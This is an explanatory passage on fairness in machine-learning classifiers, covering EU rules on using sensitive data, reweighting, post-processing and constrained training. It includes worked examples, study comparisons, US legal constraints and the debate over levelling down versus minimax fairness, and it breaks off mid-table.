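For some questions, a visible feature matters more than the demographic group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the examples of skin type in images and dialect in tests of software that detects abusive language. If the software misreads a dialect, an auditor should compare error rates across dialects. To test for racial discrimination, the auditor would do better to ask a sample of people their race, though those who answer may differ from those who refuse.

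### What EU law allows

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally made an exception for providers (organisations that develop AI systems or have them developed) that needed such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. High-risk systems include many used in employment, education and access to essential services.

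The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these newly covered organisations, the processing must be strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but Parliament and the Council insisted on "strictly".

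Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, with up-to-date security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with documentation.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
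- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

These conditions could make some audits harder. An outside auditor may not be able to see the data, and an organisation that deletes the data after correcting a bias may have to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned.

Article 4a permits this use of sensitive data but does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to do so, but the 2026 amendment postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. As of December 2026, these providers can already use sensitive data to prepare.

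## Adjusting a classifier until its error rates match

An organisation that finds a gap in error rates can change the training data (pre-processing), the way the model learns from the data (in-processing) or the finished model's decisions (post-processing). The first two require access to the training data and the training process. Post-processing requires only the model's outputs, each person's group and a sample of true outcomes, so it also works on software bought from a vendor. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed the standard post-processing method, recommend it only when an organisation can no longer invest in better features or more data.

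### Reweighting the training data

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published the best-known way of changing the data, reweighting, in 2012. It makes some training examples count for more than others, so that group and outcome are no longer related. Each example gets the weight:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) / share of people with both

In the employer's trial, half the applicants are in group B and 35% of all applicants can do the job. If group and ability were unrelated, capable people from group B would make up 17.5% of applicants. They actually make up 10%, so each of them gets a weight of 1.75:

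| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, can do the job | 500 | 0.70 | 350 |
| A, cannot | 500 | 1.30 | 650 |
| B, can do the job | 200 | 1.75 | 350 |
| B, cannot | 800 | 0.81 | 650 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 35%, so group membership no longer helps a model predict ability. The error rates will also match if the other features reveal ability equally well in both groups. Otherwise a gap will remain, because the weights depend only on the number of people in each row of the table.

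Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, used reweighting to pursue demographic parity on four datasets. The resulting models were accurate but often still had large gaps in selection rates. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested reweighting mainly on synthetic data with noise added to protect privacy. It narrowed gaps in selection rates more than gaps in true positive rates. A more drastic method, which re-encodes each person's record to hide their group, brought both gaps close to zero but made the models much less accurate. Reweighting remains popular because it is simple and works with almost any learning method. The city of Amsterdam tried it on a model for checking welfare applications.

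### Changing the finished model's decisions

Hardt and colleagues' method can be worked out by hand for a classifier whose only output is whether a person is flagged. Suppose its false and true positive rates are 10% and 80% in group 1, and 30% and 70% in group 2. Suppose also that half of each group has a positive outcome, and that false positives and false negatives are equally bad.

The method uses only a person's group and the original decision. For each group, the organisation chooses two probabilities: *p*, the chance that a flagged person stays flagged, and *q*, the chance that an unflagged person becomes flagged. The group's new rates are:

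new false positive rate = *p* × FPR + *q* × (1 − FPR)

new true positive rate = *p* × TPR + *q* × (1 − TPR)

The extreme choices give four pairs of rates, with the false positive rate first:

| Rule | *p* | *q* | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Keep every decision | 1 | 0 | 10%, 80% | 30%, 70% |
| Reverse every decision | 0 | 1 | 90%, 20% | 70%, 30% |
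| Flag everybody | 1 | 1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

On a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate, these pairs are the corners of a four-sided region for each group. The organisation can reach any point in this region by randomising, but none outside it. Equalised odds requires the same point for both groups, which must lie where the regions overlap. Here group 2's region is entirely inside group 1's, so both groups are limited to the error rates the classifier can achieve for group 2.

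Finding the best point is a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. The four unknowns are *p*₁, *q*₁, *p*₂ and *q*₂, each between 0 and 1:

minimise: false positive rate + (1 − true positive rate)

equal false positive rates: 0.1*p*₁ + 0.9*q*₁ = 0.3*p*₂ + 0.7*q*₂

equal true positive rates: 0.8*p*₁ + 0.2*q*₁ = 0.7*p*₂ + 0.3*q*₂

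A linear program always has a best solution at a corner, so it is enough to compare the four corners of group 2's region. Flagging nobody or everybody gets half of all cases wrong, and reversing every decision gets 70% wrong. Keeping group 2's decisions gets 30% wrong, which is the best available. Group 1 must therefore move to 30% and 70% as well, which requires *p*₁ = 0.814 and *q*₁ = 0.243. The organisation clears about 19% of group 1's flagged people at random and flags about 24% of its unflagged people. If there are 1,000 people in the group, the changes are:

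| Group 1 | Flagged before | Cleared at random | Newly flagged | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive outcome | 400 | 74 | 24 | 350 |
| Negative outcome | 50 | 9 | 109 | 150 |

Errors in group 1 double from 150 to 300, and nobody in group 2 gets a different decision. This is levelling down.

The best point depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a false positive is more than 7/3 times as bad as a missed positive, the best rule with equalised odds is to flag nobody in either group, although the original classifier would still be useful for group 1 until the ratio reached 8. Under equal opportunity, which is less demanding, the organisation would clear 12.5% of group 1's flagged people at random, lowering the group's true positive rate to 70% and its false positive rate to 8.75%. Group 1's overall error rate would rise from 15% to about 19%, compared with 30% under equalised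 odds. If equalised odds allowed a gap of 5 percentage points in each rate, group 1 could have a false positive rate of 25% and a true positive rate of 75%, for an overall error rate of 25%.

A score offers more choices than a single yes-or-no prediction, because the organisation can use any pair of true and false positive rates on a group's ROC curve. By choosing randomly between two thresholds, it can also get any pair on the straight line between their points on the curve. For example, a lender might approve everyone in a group who scores above 700, reject everyone below 600 and draw lots for the rest. Under equalised odds, the best true positive rate at a given false positive rate is the best one achievable for the group that is hardest to predict at that false positive rate. Equal opportunity normally needs only one threshold per group, without a lottery.

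Lotteries also make decisions harder to reproduce. Fairlearn, a widely used software toolkit, includes a version of this method. Narla found that this version gave different results in otherwise identical runs until he fixed the seed of its random number generator. An organisation that has to explain its decisions later should therefore record the seed.

### What each criterion cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues calculated what their criteria would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They compared Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people, and counted as defaulters those who fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed that a loan was worth making if the applicant had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which means a default costs about 4.6 times what a good loan earns. The most profitable policy sets a separate threshold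 for each group, at the score where 82% of its members do not default. The other policies kept these shares of its profit:

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single threshold, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. Demographic parity reversed this gap. Equal opportunity removed the gap at about a quarter of the cost of demographic parity.

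Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted defaults better among white people than in the other groups. Under equalised odds, the lender could not use this extra accuracy, since doing so would have given loans to a smaller share of defaulters among white people than in the other groups. Reliable borrowers in every group also found it slightly harder to qualify.

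These profits come from a calculation, and no lender tested the policies. Counting a default on any account also overstates the risk of a single loan. At the score where 18% of people defaulted on some account, the chance of default on a new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose this broader definition partly because it made the difference between their two criteria easier to see. A lender with better scores or different costs would get different percentages.

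### Training under constraints

Agarwal and colleagues build the criterion into training. Their method looks for the most accurate classifier whose gaps stay within a chosen limit. For equalised odds, a gap is the difference between a group's true or false positive rate and the rate for everyone. They treat the problem as a game between a learner, which wants a low total, and an opponent, which wants a high one:

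total = error rate + sum of penalties × (gap − allowed gap)

The opponent sets the penalties, up to a fixed overall limit. The game proceeds in rounds:

1. The opponent starts with the same penalty on every constraint.
2. The learner trains the classifier that gives the lowest total under the current penalties.
3. The opponent measures the new classifier's gaps and shifts the penalties towards the constraints it breaks most.
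4. The learner trains again. The game stops when neither side could gain more than a small preset amount by changing its average play.

The method keeps the classifier from each round. For each new person, it picks one at random and uses that classifier's decision.

The learner can use ordinary training software, because the penalties only change how much each mistake counts. Suppose there are two equally large groups, half of each has a negative outcome, and group 2's false positive rate is too high. The opponent puts a penalty of 0.1 on that gap and none on the others. Negative cases from group 2 are a quarter of the data, and all negative cases together are half, so a false positive now costs:

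group 2: 1 + 0.1/0.25 − 0.1/0.5 = 1.2

group 1: 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8

The next classifier will therefore try harder to avoid false positives in group 2. If the gap remains, the opponent increases the penalty.

This method does not require data on anyone's group after training. It also works for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy, but not for predictive parity or calibration, because those criteria sort people by the model's output. Its guarantee is weaker for small groups, because the gap among new people can exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the training data include more people with each combination of group and outcome.

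Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with post-processing on census data from the US and the Netherlands, COMPAS data and records of law students. Their method generally did as well or better. Post-processing left no statistically detectable gap but sometimes made more errors than the constrained classifiers with similarly small gaps.

### When post-processing is the best method

Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing can produce the best possible classifier with equalised odds if the original score is the true probability of a positive outcome, given all the features and the person's group. The adjustment needs only the score and the group. They also showed that a score close to this ideal works nearly as well. If its true and false positive rates are within 1 percentage point of the ideal score's at every threshold and in every group, the expected loss rises by at most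 about 0.028, where the worst error has a loss of 1.

The result can be much worse if the model outputs only decisions. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, give an example with one yes-or-no feature and two groups. In one version, group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time, and the feature matches it 80% of the time in both groups. A model trained to make as few errors as possible ignores the feature and flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Post-processing cannot recover the feature from these decisions, so the best rule it can produce that meets equalised odds is wrong half the time. A rule that used only the feature would also meet equalised odds and be wrong 20% of the time.

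Probabilities would have preserved the missing information. The chances of a positive outcome in the example are:

| | Feature is yes | Feature is no |
|---|---|---|
| Group mostly positive | 97% | 69% |
| Group mostly negative | 31% | 3% |

A threshold of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second flags exactly the people whose feature is yes. An organisation should therefore post-process probabilities rather than decisions whenever it can get the probabilities.

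Training a model to estimate probabilities does not help if the model is too simple. Woodworth and colleagues show that a model limited to a single feature would again choose group membership. They recommend constraining the model during training and then correcting the remaining gap with fresh data. They also prove that finding the best constrained classifier is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods have to approximate it.

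Combining constrained training with post-processing has not helped much in practice. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reports an experiment on two datasets in which researchers trained a model under constraints until its gap fell below a set level, then post-processed it. The results were usually between those of the two methods used separately.

### How the methods compare

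Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that earlier comparisons of post-processing with more elaborate methods had two flaws. The comparisons often gave the methods different underlying models, and they required exactly equal error rates from post-processing while allowing the other methods small gaps. For years, most researchers had assumed that the more elaborate methods would perform better.

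To correct the first flaw, Cruz and Hardt took each model trained for fairness and chose new thresholds for each group to make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This step, which they called "unprocessing", showed how good each model's underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and post-processed it to every level of equality. To correct the second flaw, they used a linear program with an adjustable tolerance.

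They trained 11,000 models in 11 scenarios on six datasets, mostly from the US census. Each scenario covered 20 combinations of learning method and fairness method, with 50 versions of each. In every scenario, the most accurate model, once post-processed, matched or beat all the others at every level of equality, within the margin of error. Post-processing was also much faster than Agarwal and colleagues' method, which took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

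Still, on three of the five main census datasets, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, where standard methods may already estimate probabilities well, so their result may not hold for images or text. For tabular data, their experiments are strong evidence against Ferrara's claim, in a 2026 overview, that training under constraints typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

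Post-processing also did well in Angelozzi and Arcolezi's 2026 benchmark, which compared eight methods on four datasets, with three types of model and 20 repetitions. Two post-processing methods, Hardt and colleagues' and one that changes only decisions close to the threshold, gave some of the best trade-offs. Constrained training kept more of the models' accuracy but narrowed the gaps less. These findings apply mainly to models trained on privacy-protected synthetic data.

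Newer models show a similar trade-off. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* adds fairness to the training of a foundation model, which learns from many tables so that it can make predictions about new ones. Over 12 tasks, the mildest version reduced the equalised-odds gap by 43% and accuracy by 5% compared with an ordinary model of this kind. The strictest reduced the gap by 86% and accuracy by 11%.

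Narla's eight evaluations show how one standard tool, Fairlearn's version of post-processing, performs on many different problems. Each evaluation covered two or three types of model, and two used the same law-school data. Success depended on the size of the original gap in error rates:

| Equalised-odds gap before | Combinations of model and evaluation | Gap became smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 12 |
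| Below 10 points | 7 | 3 |

After adjustment, the gap in error rates between groups fell from 53 points to less than 1 in one law-school model, but grew from 7 points to 18 in a model of agricultural loans. An organisation with a small gap may therefore do better not to adjust its classifier.

Some of these results were unreliable because groups were tiny or thresholds were chosen on training data. One COMPAS model seemed to have a gap of 100 points before adjustment, but the test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Without those groups, the gap was 30 points. Choosing thresholds on training data, as Fairlearn's own examples do, works badly for random forests, because they fit that data almost perfectly and their scores on it are misleading.

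Adjusting a classifier can narrow the gap in error rates without improving its decisions. In data from Lending Club, an online lender, one model originally predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers, but much more often for those on low incomes. After adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, although only 20% had defaulted. Part of this change came from the settings of the adjustment tool, which gave more weight to catching defaults than the original model had.

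Many colleges buy software that predicts which students will drop out, and the vendor does not let them change the model, so post-processing is often their only option. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), McConvey, Zhai and colleagues built a substitute model from 168,550 student records at a college in Ontario, Canada, and tried six methods of adjusting its output. The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the gaps. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Before using such a method, a college should check which students the method would add to advisers' lists and which it would remove.

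### Thresholds by race or sex in US law

Post-processing usually gives each group its own threshold, so it treats people differently because of their group. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A classifier that scores job applicants would probably count as such a test.

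Separate thresholds are also legally risky in other fields, though the rules differ. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. Under the Constitution, government bodies may classify people by race only when this is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test the Supreme Court applied strictly in 2023 when it ruled against race-conscious university admissions. The test for classifying people by sex is somewhat less strict. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court rejected a defendant's objection to COMPAS's use of sex because including sex made the predictions more accurate. An agency that gave up accuracy to equalise error rates could not rely on the same argument.

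Constrained training may be legally safer, because it can use group labels only during training and then apply one rule to everyone. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this view some support. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. But the Court said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before they give it. It is unsettled whether training a model with racial labels counts as designing a fair test.

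Employers also have a legal reason to reduce disparities. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disproportionately excludes a group can be illegal unless the employer can justify it, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised this doctrine in employment law in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. These cases usually compare selection rates, so employers are not required to equalise error rates, and doing so is not a guaranteed defence. The four-fifths guideline for selection rates is specific to employment, and Narla points out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not adopt it.

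Under an executive order from April 2025, federal policy is to avoid using disparate impact wherever possible, and agencies must give such cases low priority and begin removing the doctrine from their rules. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

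An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves, and states can enforce their own laws. An employer can therefore still be liable if its classifier disproportionately rejects one group, but it cannot solve the problem by giving that group a lower cut-off.

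## What equality costs and who pays

Equalising error rates can make a classifier worse for one group without improving it for anyone else. In the earlier post-processing example, errors in the better-served group rose from 150 to 300 per 1,000 people, while no decisions changed in the other group. One of the main disputes about these criteria is how often this happens and whether it is ever justified.

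### The hardest group sets the limit

Hardt and colleagues showed that, under equalised odds, no group's true positive rate at a given false positive rate can exceed the lowest of the groups' ROC curves at that rate.

Moving a group along its ROC curve reduces one kind of error and increases the other, while moving it below the curve adds errors without reducing either kind. Suppose that, at the same false positive rate, a hospital's software can detect 90% of cancers in one group and 75% in another. Equalised odds at that rate requires levelling down, in which the hospital misses another 15 of every 100 cancers in the first group without diagnosing any more in the second.

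The hospital could achieve equal opportunity without such a loss by lowering the threshold for the second group until it detected 90% of cancers there too, though this would lead to more needless biopsies. Some losses under equalised odds benefit other people. If a college has a fixed number of places, a place that one group loses goes to somebody else, but missing one patient's cancer does not help another patient get diagnosed.

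The same limit applies to overall error. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proved that if two groups have exactly the same average loss, that loss can't be lower than the best achievable for the harder group. Suppose the best achievable error is 5% for a majority that makes up 90% of the population and 20% for the remaining minority. Without a fairness constraint, the lowest overall error is 6.5%. If the two groups must have equal error rates, it is at least 20%. If the majority's error rate is allowed to be as low as half the minority's, the minimum falls to 11%.

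Than also argues that limited data cause disparities even when a perfect rule exists for both groups, because a small group supplies few examples. But the supporting theorem shows only that, for any learning method, there is a case in which the ratio of the groups' errors averages at least one quarter. Equal errors have a ratio of one, so this bound does not rule out equality.

### Noise that affects only one group

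*Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives an example of how severe the limit can be. Two groups are the same size, and half of each has a positive outcome. The only information about a person is a test that reads positive or negative. In the first case, the test is wrong about 5% of people in each group. In the second, it is always right about group 1 and wrong about 10% of group 2. In both cases, following the test gives an overall error rate of 5%.

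Following the test satisfies equalised odds in the first case but not in the second. Suppose the rule in the second case cannot use group membership. Let *p* be the chance that it flags someone with a positive reading, and *q* the chance that it flags someone with a negative one. The false positive rates are:

group 1: *q*

group 2: 0.9*q* + 0.1*p*

These are equal only if *p* = *q*, which means the rule ignores the test. Every such rule is wrong half the time. The same is true for any amount of extra noise in one group, however small.

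A rule that can use group membership does much better. It can follow the test in group 2 and reverse a random 10% of the readings in group 1, which raises group 1's error from zero to 10% and leaves group 2's at 10%. But if the test were wrong for half of group 2, it would be useless there, and to keep the error rates equal, even this rule would have to ignore the test for everyone.

Allowing a small gap in error rates also reduces the loss of accuracy. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a rule that cannot use group membership could have error rates of 25% and 30%. With a tolerance of 10 points, it could follow the test. Real data also contain far more than one yes-or-no reading, including clues to group membership, so accuracy is unlikely to collapse completely. Still, the example shows that banning the use of race or sex at the moment of decision can greatly increase the accuracy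 lost by equalizing error rates exactly.

### Levelling down in medical images

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found levelling down in practice. They trained models on two large collections of X-rays to recognise a fracture, a collapsed lung or the absence of any finding, and compared results by race, sex and age. Three of their methods added a penalty for violating equalised odds, and the researchers gradually increased this penalty.

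A large penalty closed the gaps in error rates, but it also made the models much worse at ranking patients by risk and made their probabilities less accurate. No group did better overall at any penalty level, because each gain in true positive rate came with a loss in true negative rate.

Some of the original gap may have come from errors in the diagnostic labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had labelled as showing no finding, only 64.1% of the labels were right. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, and the models also performed worst in older patients. Penalising a model for a gap caused by label errors does not correct the labels.

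Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, discuss another possible reason why equalizing error rates can make a model worse, which Dominik Zietlow and colleagues identified in image recognition. A large image model can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its training errors are close to zero in every group. The differences between those errors are therefore a poor guide to the gaps on new images. A method that relies on them may narrow the gaps on new images only because it makes the whole model worse.

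More recent results on X-rays are mixed. In *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) edited images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients to hide signs of sex and age, then trained a diagnostic model on the edited images. At a moderate level of editing, the average AUC across 15 findings stayed within five percentage points of its level for unedited images, and the AUC of the worst-served group stayed near 0.70. But the editing only partly hid patients' sex, which another model could still recognise with an AUC of about 0.80.

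Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*. For each batch of training images, their method finds the group whose positive cases have the lowest average score and the group whose negative cases have the highest. It then penalises the model for ranking those cases wrongly. They measured disparity as one minus the average of two ratios: the lowest group's true positive rate divided by the highest group's, and the same ratio for false positive rates.

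The new method cut the average disparity across age, race and sex from about 0.25 to 0.13 on 82,282 chest X-rays, while reducing AUC by only 0.007. Five older methods left disparities of 0.15 to 0.20 and reduced AUC by 0.008 to 0.022. On 3,300 eye scans, the new method cut disparity from 0.35 to 0.23 and AUC by 0.006. These AUC figures cover all patients together, so they don't show whether every group kept its accuracy. Narrowing the gaps badly damaged model performance in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but these results show that this need not happen with medical images.

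### Gains and losses in tabular data

The results are different for tables of personal records. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 32 tasks, each pairing a dataset on income, credit, reoffending, marketing or health with one of four types of model. They repeated each test 20 times. A positive decision is the favourable one in these tasks.

The worse-off group's true positive rate rose significantly in 142 of the 256 combinations of method and task, and fell in 11. The better-off group's rate fell in 130 and rose in 19. Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods do not harm everyone but move benefits from one group to the other. The averages for two of the methods are:

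| | Worse-off group: true positive rate | Worse-off group: false positive rate | Better-off group: true positive rate | Better-off group: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 60.5% | 22.9% | 70.4% | 33.4% |
| Hardt and colleagues' post-processing | 63.1% | 28.7% | 66.0% | 32.3% |
| Reweighting | 66.1% | 26.7% | 64.6% | 29.1% |

The conclusion depends partly on what counts as a benefit. With post-processing, more qualified people in the worse-off group got a favourable decision, but the number of unqualified people who got one rose even faster. The difference between the true and false positive rates, which measures how well the classifier tells qualified people from unqualified ones, fell from 38 to 34 points in the worse-off group and from 37 to 34 in the better-off group. By that measure, post-processing made both groups worse off. Reweighting raised the difference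 to 39 points in the worse-off group and lowered it to 36 in the better-off group.

The contrast with X-rays may also be partly due to what the studies measured. Zhang and colleagues looked mainly at how well a model distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones, which changing the threshold cannot improve. Chen and colleagues counted favourable decisions, and lowering the threshold produces more of them.

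### The case against equality through harm

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down is rarely justified. Their main example is software that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can first flag more Black patients whose results are uncertain, accepting some false alarms to find more cancers. If a gap remains when further false alarms would do too much harm, the hospital could still close it by clearing some white patients whom the software had flagged. More white patients would then have undetected cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

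Standard methods tend to make this second change because they search for the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such decisions. Raising one group to the other's level would require changing more certain decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that the methods improved the chosen rate for one group and worsened it for the other. A user who looked only at the gap, the figure fairness reports usually give, would not notice the loss.

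Critics also object to what levelling down communicates. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access, but the city had made clear that it would rather have no pools than shared ones.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some cases. A college that has always spent far more on men's sport may have to cut the men's budget if it can't afford to spend as much on women's. Levelling down can also be a temporary protest, as when a county in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Neither exception applies to a cancer test, because detecting one patient's tumour takes nothing away from another patient.

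The argument is weaker when the worse-served group gains something, as in the toolkit examples, but the other group's loss may still be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues applied MirrorFair, a recent method, only to the worse-off group. That group still gained and the other lost nothing, while the share of people who got a favourable decision was only about one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. This supports the claim that much of the harm is avoidable, at least when an organisation can make a few more favourable decisions.

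Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. A hospital might require its software to find at least 85% of cancers in every group and then choose the most accurate model that does so. *OxEnsemble* (2025) recommends the same approach for medical imaging, where worsening results for some groups to match others can lead to deaths. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and there may be no available model that reaches it for the group that is hardest to classify.

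### Whether equal rates lead to better data

Hardt and colleagues argue that requiring equal error rates gives companies an incentive to collect better data. Without a constraint, a company has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group. Under equalised odds, poor predictions for that group lower the company's performance on everyone.

The classifier from the post-processing example shows how strong this incentive could be. It misclassifies 15% of one group and 30% of the other. Suppose the second group is 5% of the population. Without a constraint, the overall error is 15.75%, and improving the second group's predictions to match the first's would reduce it by 0.75 percentage points. Under equalised odds, everyone has an error of 30%, and the same improvement would reduce it by 15 points, so the company would gain 20 times as much accuracy.

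Hardt and colleagues support this with reasoning and their calculations about lending, not with observations of how companies respond. Some evidence supports one part of the argument, that better data can narrow gaps. Solomon and colleagues cite a study by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and others, in which training on combined X-rays from three sources halved the gaps in true positive rates. But that does not show that requiring equal rates would lead a hospital or software company to collect better data.

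A company could also respond less helpfully, by making predictions worse for the better-served group, which is cheap and immediate, or by no longer offering the service. Corbett-Davies and Goel's experiment with COMPAS data showed that degrading the information about one group can equalise false positive rates. If a disease is harder to detect in one group, more data may not help, and patients would receive less accurate predictions indefinitely for the sake of equality. The incentive is most plausible when the developer pays for the errors and can realistically reduce them.

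### Helping the worst-served group

The worst-group criterion, also called minimax fairness, avoids the most obvious kind of levelling down. It asks for the classifier whose highest group error is as low as possible:

minimise over classifiers: the largest of error₁, error₂, …

Some rule always comes at least as close to this goal as any other, whatever the base rates, so the criterion does not lead to the kind of impossibility theorem that applies to equal rates. The developer still has to decide which error to use. One way to train such a classifier is:

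1. Train a model with every person counting equally.
2. Measure each group's error.
3. Increase the weight of the group with the highest error.
4. Train again, and repeat until the highest error stops falling.

GroupDRO, a common version, adjusts the weights after every small batch of training examples. Suppose group 1 is 80% of the population and group 2 is 20%, and that no available rule has an error below 20% in group 2. The developer compares three rules:

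| Rule | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error | 8% | 30% | 12.4% |
| Worst-group criterion | 12% | 20% | 13.6% |
| Equal errors | 20% | 20% | 20.0% |

In the first round, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the first rule has the lowest total. Group 2 has the higher error, so the developer doubles its weight to 0.4. The totals are now:

- Lowest overall error: 0.8 × 8 + 0.4 × 30 = 18.4
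- Worst-group criterion: 0.8 × 12 + 0.4 × 20 = 17.6
- Equal errors: 0.8 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 24.0

The second rule is best, and increasing group 2's weight further does not change that. The equal rule can never be best, because in a population of 1,000 it makes 64 more mistakes about group 1 than the second rule does, and no fewer about group 2.

Strictly, though, the criterion treats the last two rules as equally good, since both have a highest error of 20%. It also needs to require what economists call Pareto optimality, which means that no other rule could help one group without hurting another. Zhang and colleagues recommend this condition.

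The worst-group criterion has a more serious weakness when one group is inherently harder to predict. Older patients may be such a group because they often have several illnesses. Suppose a fourth rule has errors of 19% in group 1 and 19.9% in group 2. The criterion ranks it above the rule with 12% and 20%, because 19.9 is less than 20. In a population of 1,000, the fourth rule would make 56 more mistakes about group 1 and, on average, 0.2 fewer about group 2. Requiring Pareto optimality does not rule it out, because group 2 does gain slightly. If bad labels cause the high error, training will concentrate on the least reliable records.

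Zhang and colleagues tested GroupDRO and two other methods that try to improve the worst results. None did better for the worst-served group than balancing the training data so that each group had equal weight.

Reporting the worst group's result is useful even when training does not target it. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) combines it with a "levelling-up" score. The score is the fraction of groups that improve, counting up from the group the original system served worst and stopping at the first that does not improve. If the two worst-served of four groups improve and the third does not, the score is 2/4. A method that narrows the gap only by harming the best-served group scores zero.

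### When equality costs little

In 2021, Kit Rodolfa and colleagues reported that equalising true positive rates across groups led to negligible losses of accuracy in several public-policy projects. They used a separate cut-off for each group, in settings where agencies could help only a fixed number of people.

The loss is small in such cases because the people swapped have similar scores. Suppose an agency has 1,000 places and accepts everyone with at least a 50% chance of needing help. To equalise true positive rates, it replaces 100 people from one group, whose chances average 52%, with 100 from another, whose chances average 48%. The agency will then help about four fewer people who need it, which lowers precision by 0.4 percentage points.

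The loss grows faster than the number of people replaced. If the agency had to replace 200 people, it would have to move further from the cut-off, and the averages might be 54% and 46%. It would then help about 16 fewer people who need it, four times the loss from replacing 100.

Hardt and colleagues' lender lost about 7% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 20% under equalised odds. Its problem was harder because its groups had very different scores and defaults were expensive. Zhang and colleagues made their X-ray models perform worse, but their case is different again because they changed how the models learned instead of adjusting the cut-offs on a good score.

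An organisation can expect to lose little accuracy if it equalises only one error rate, allows a small gap between groups, has a score that works about equally well in each group and can legally use separate cut-offs. Even then, accuracy can fall much more for a small group than it does overall. If a group is 10% of the population, a rise of five percentage points in its error rate adds only half a percentage point to the overall error rate.

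## Checking combinations of the named groups

Equal averages for whole groups can hide large differences within them. Suppose an insurer's fraud check covers 1,000 honest claimants, 250 from each combination of two races and two sexes, and wrongly flags 200 of them:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
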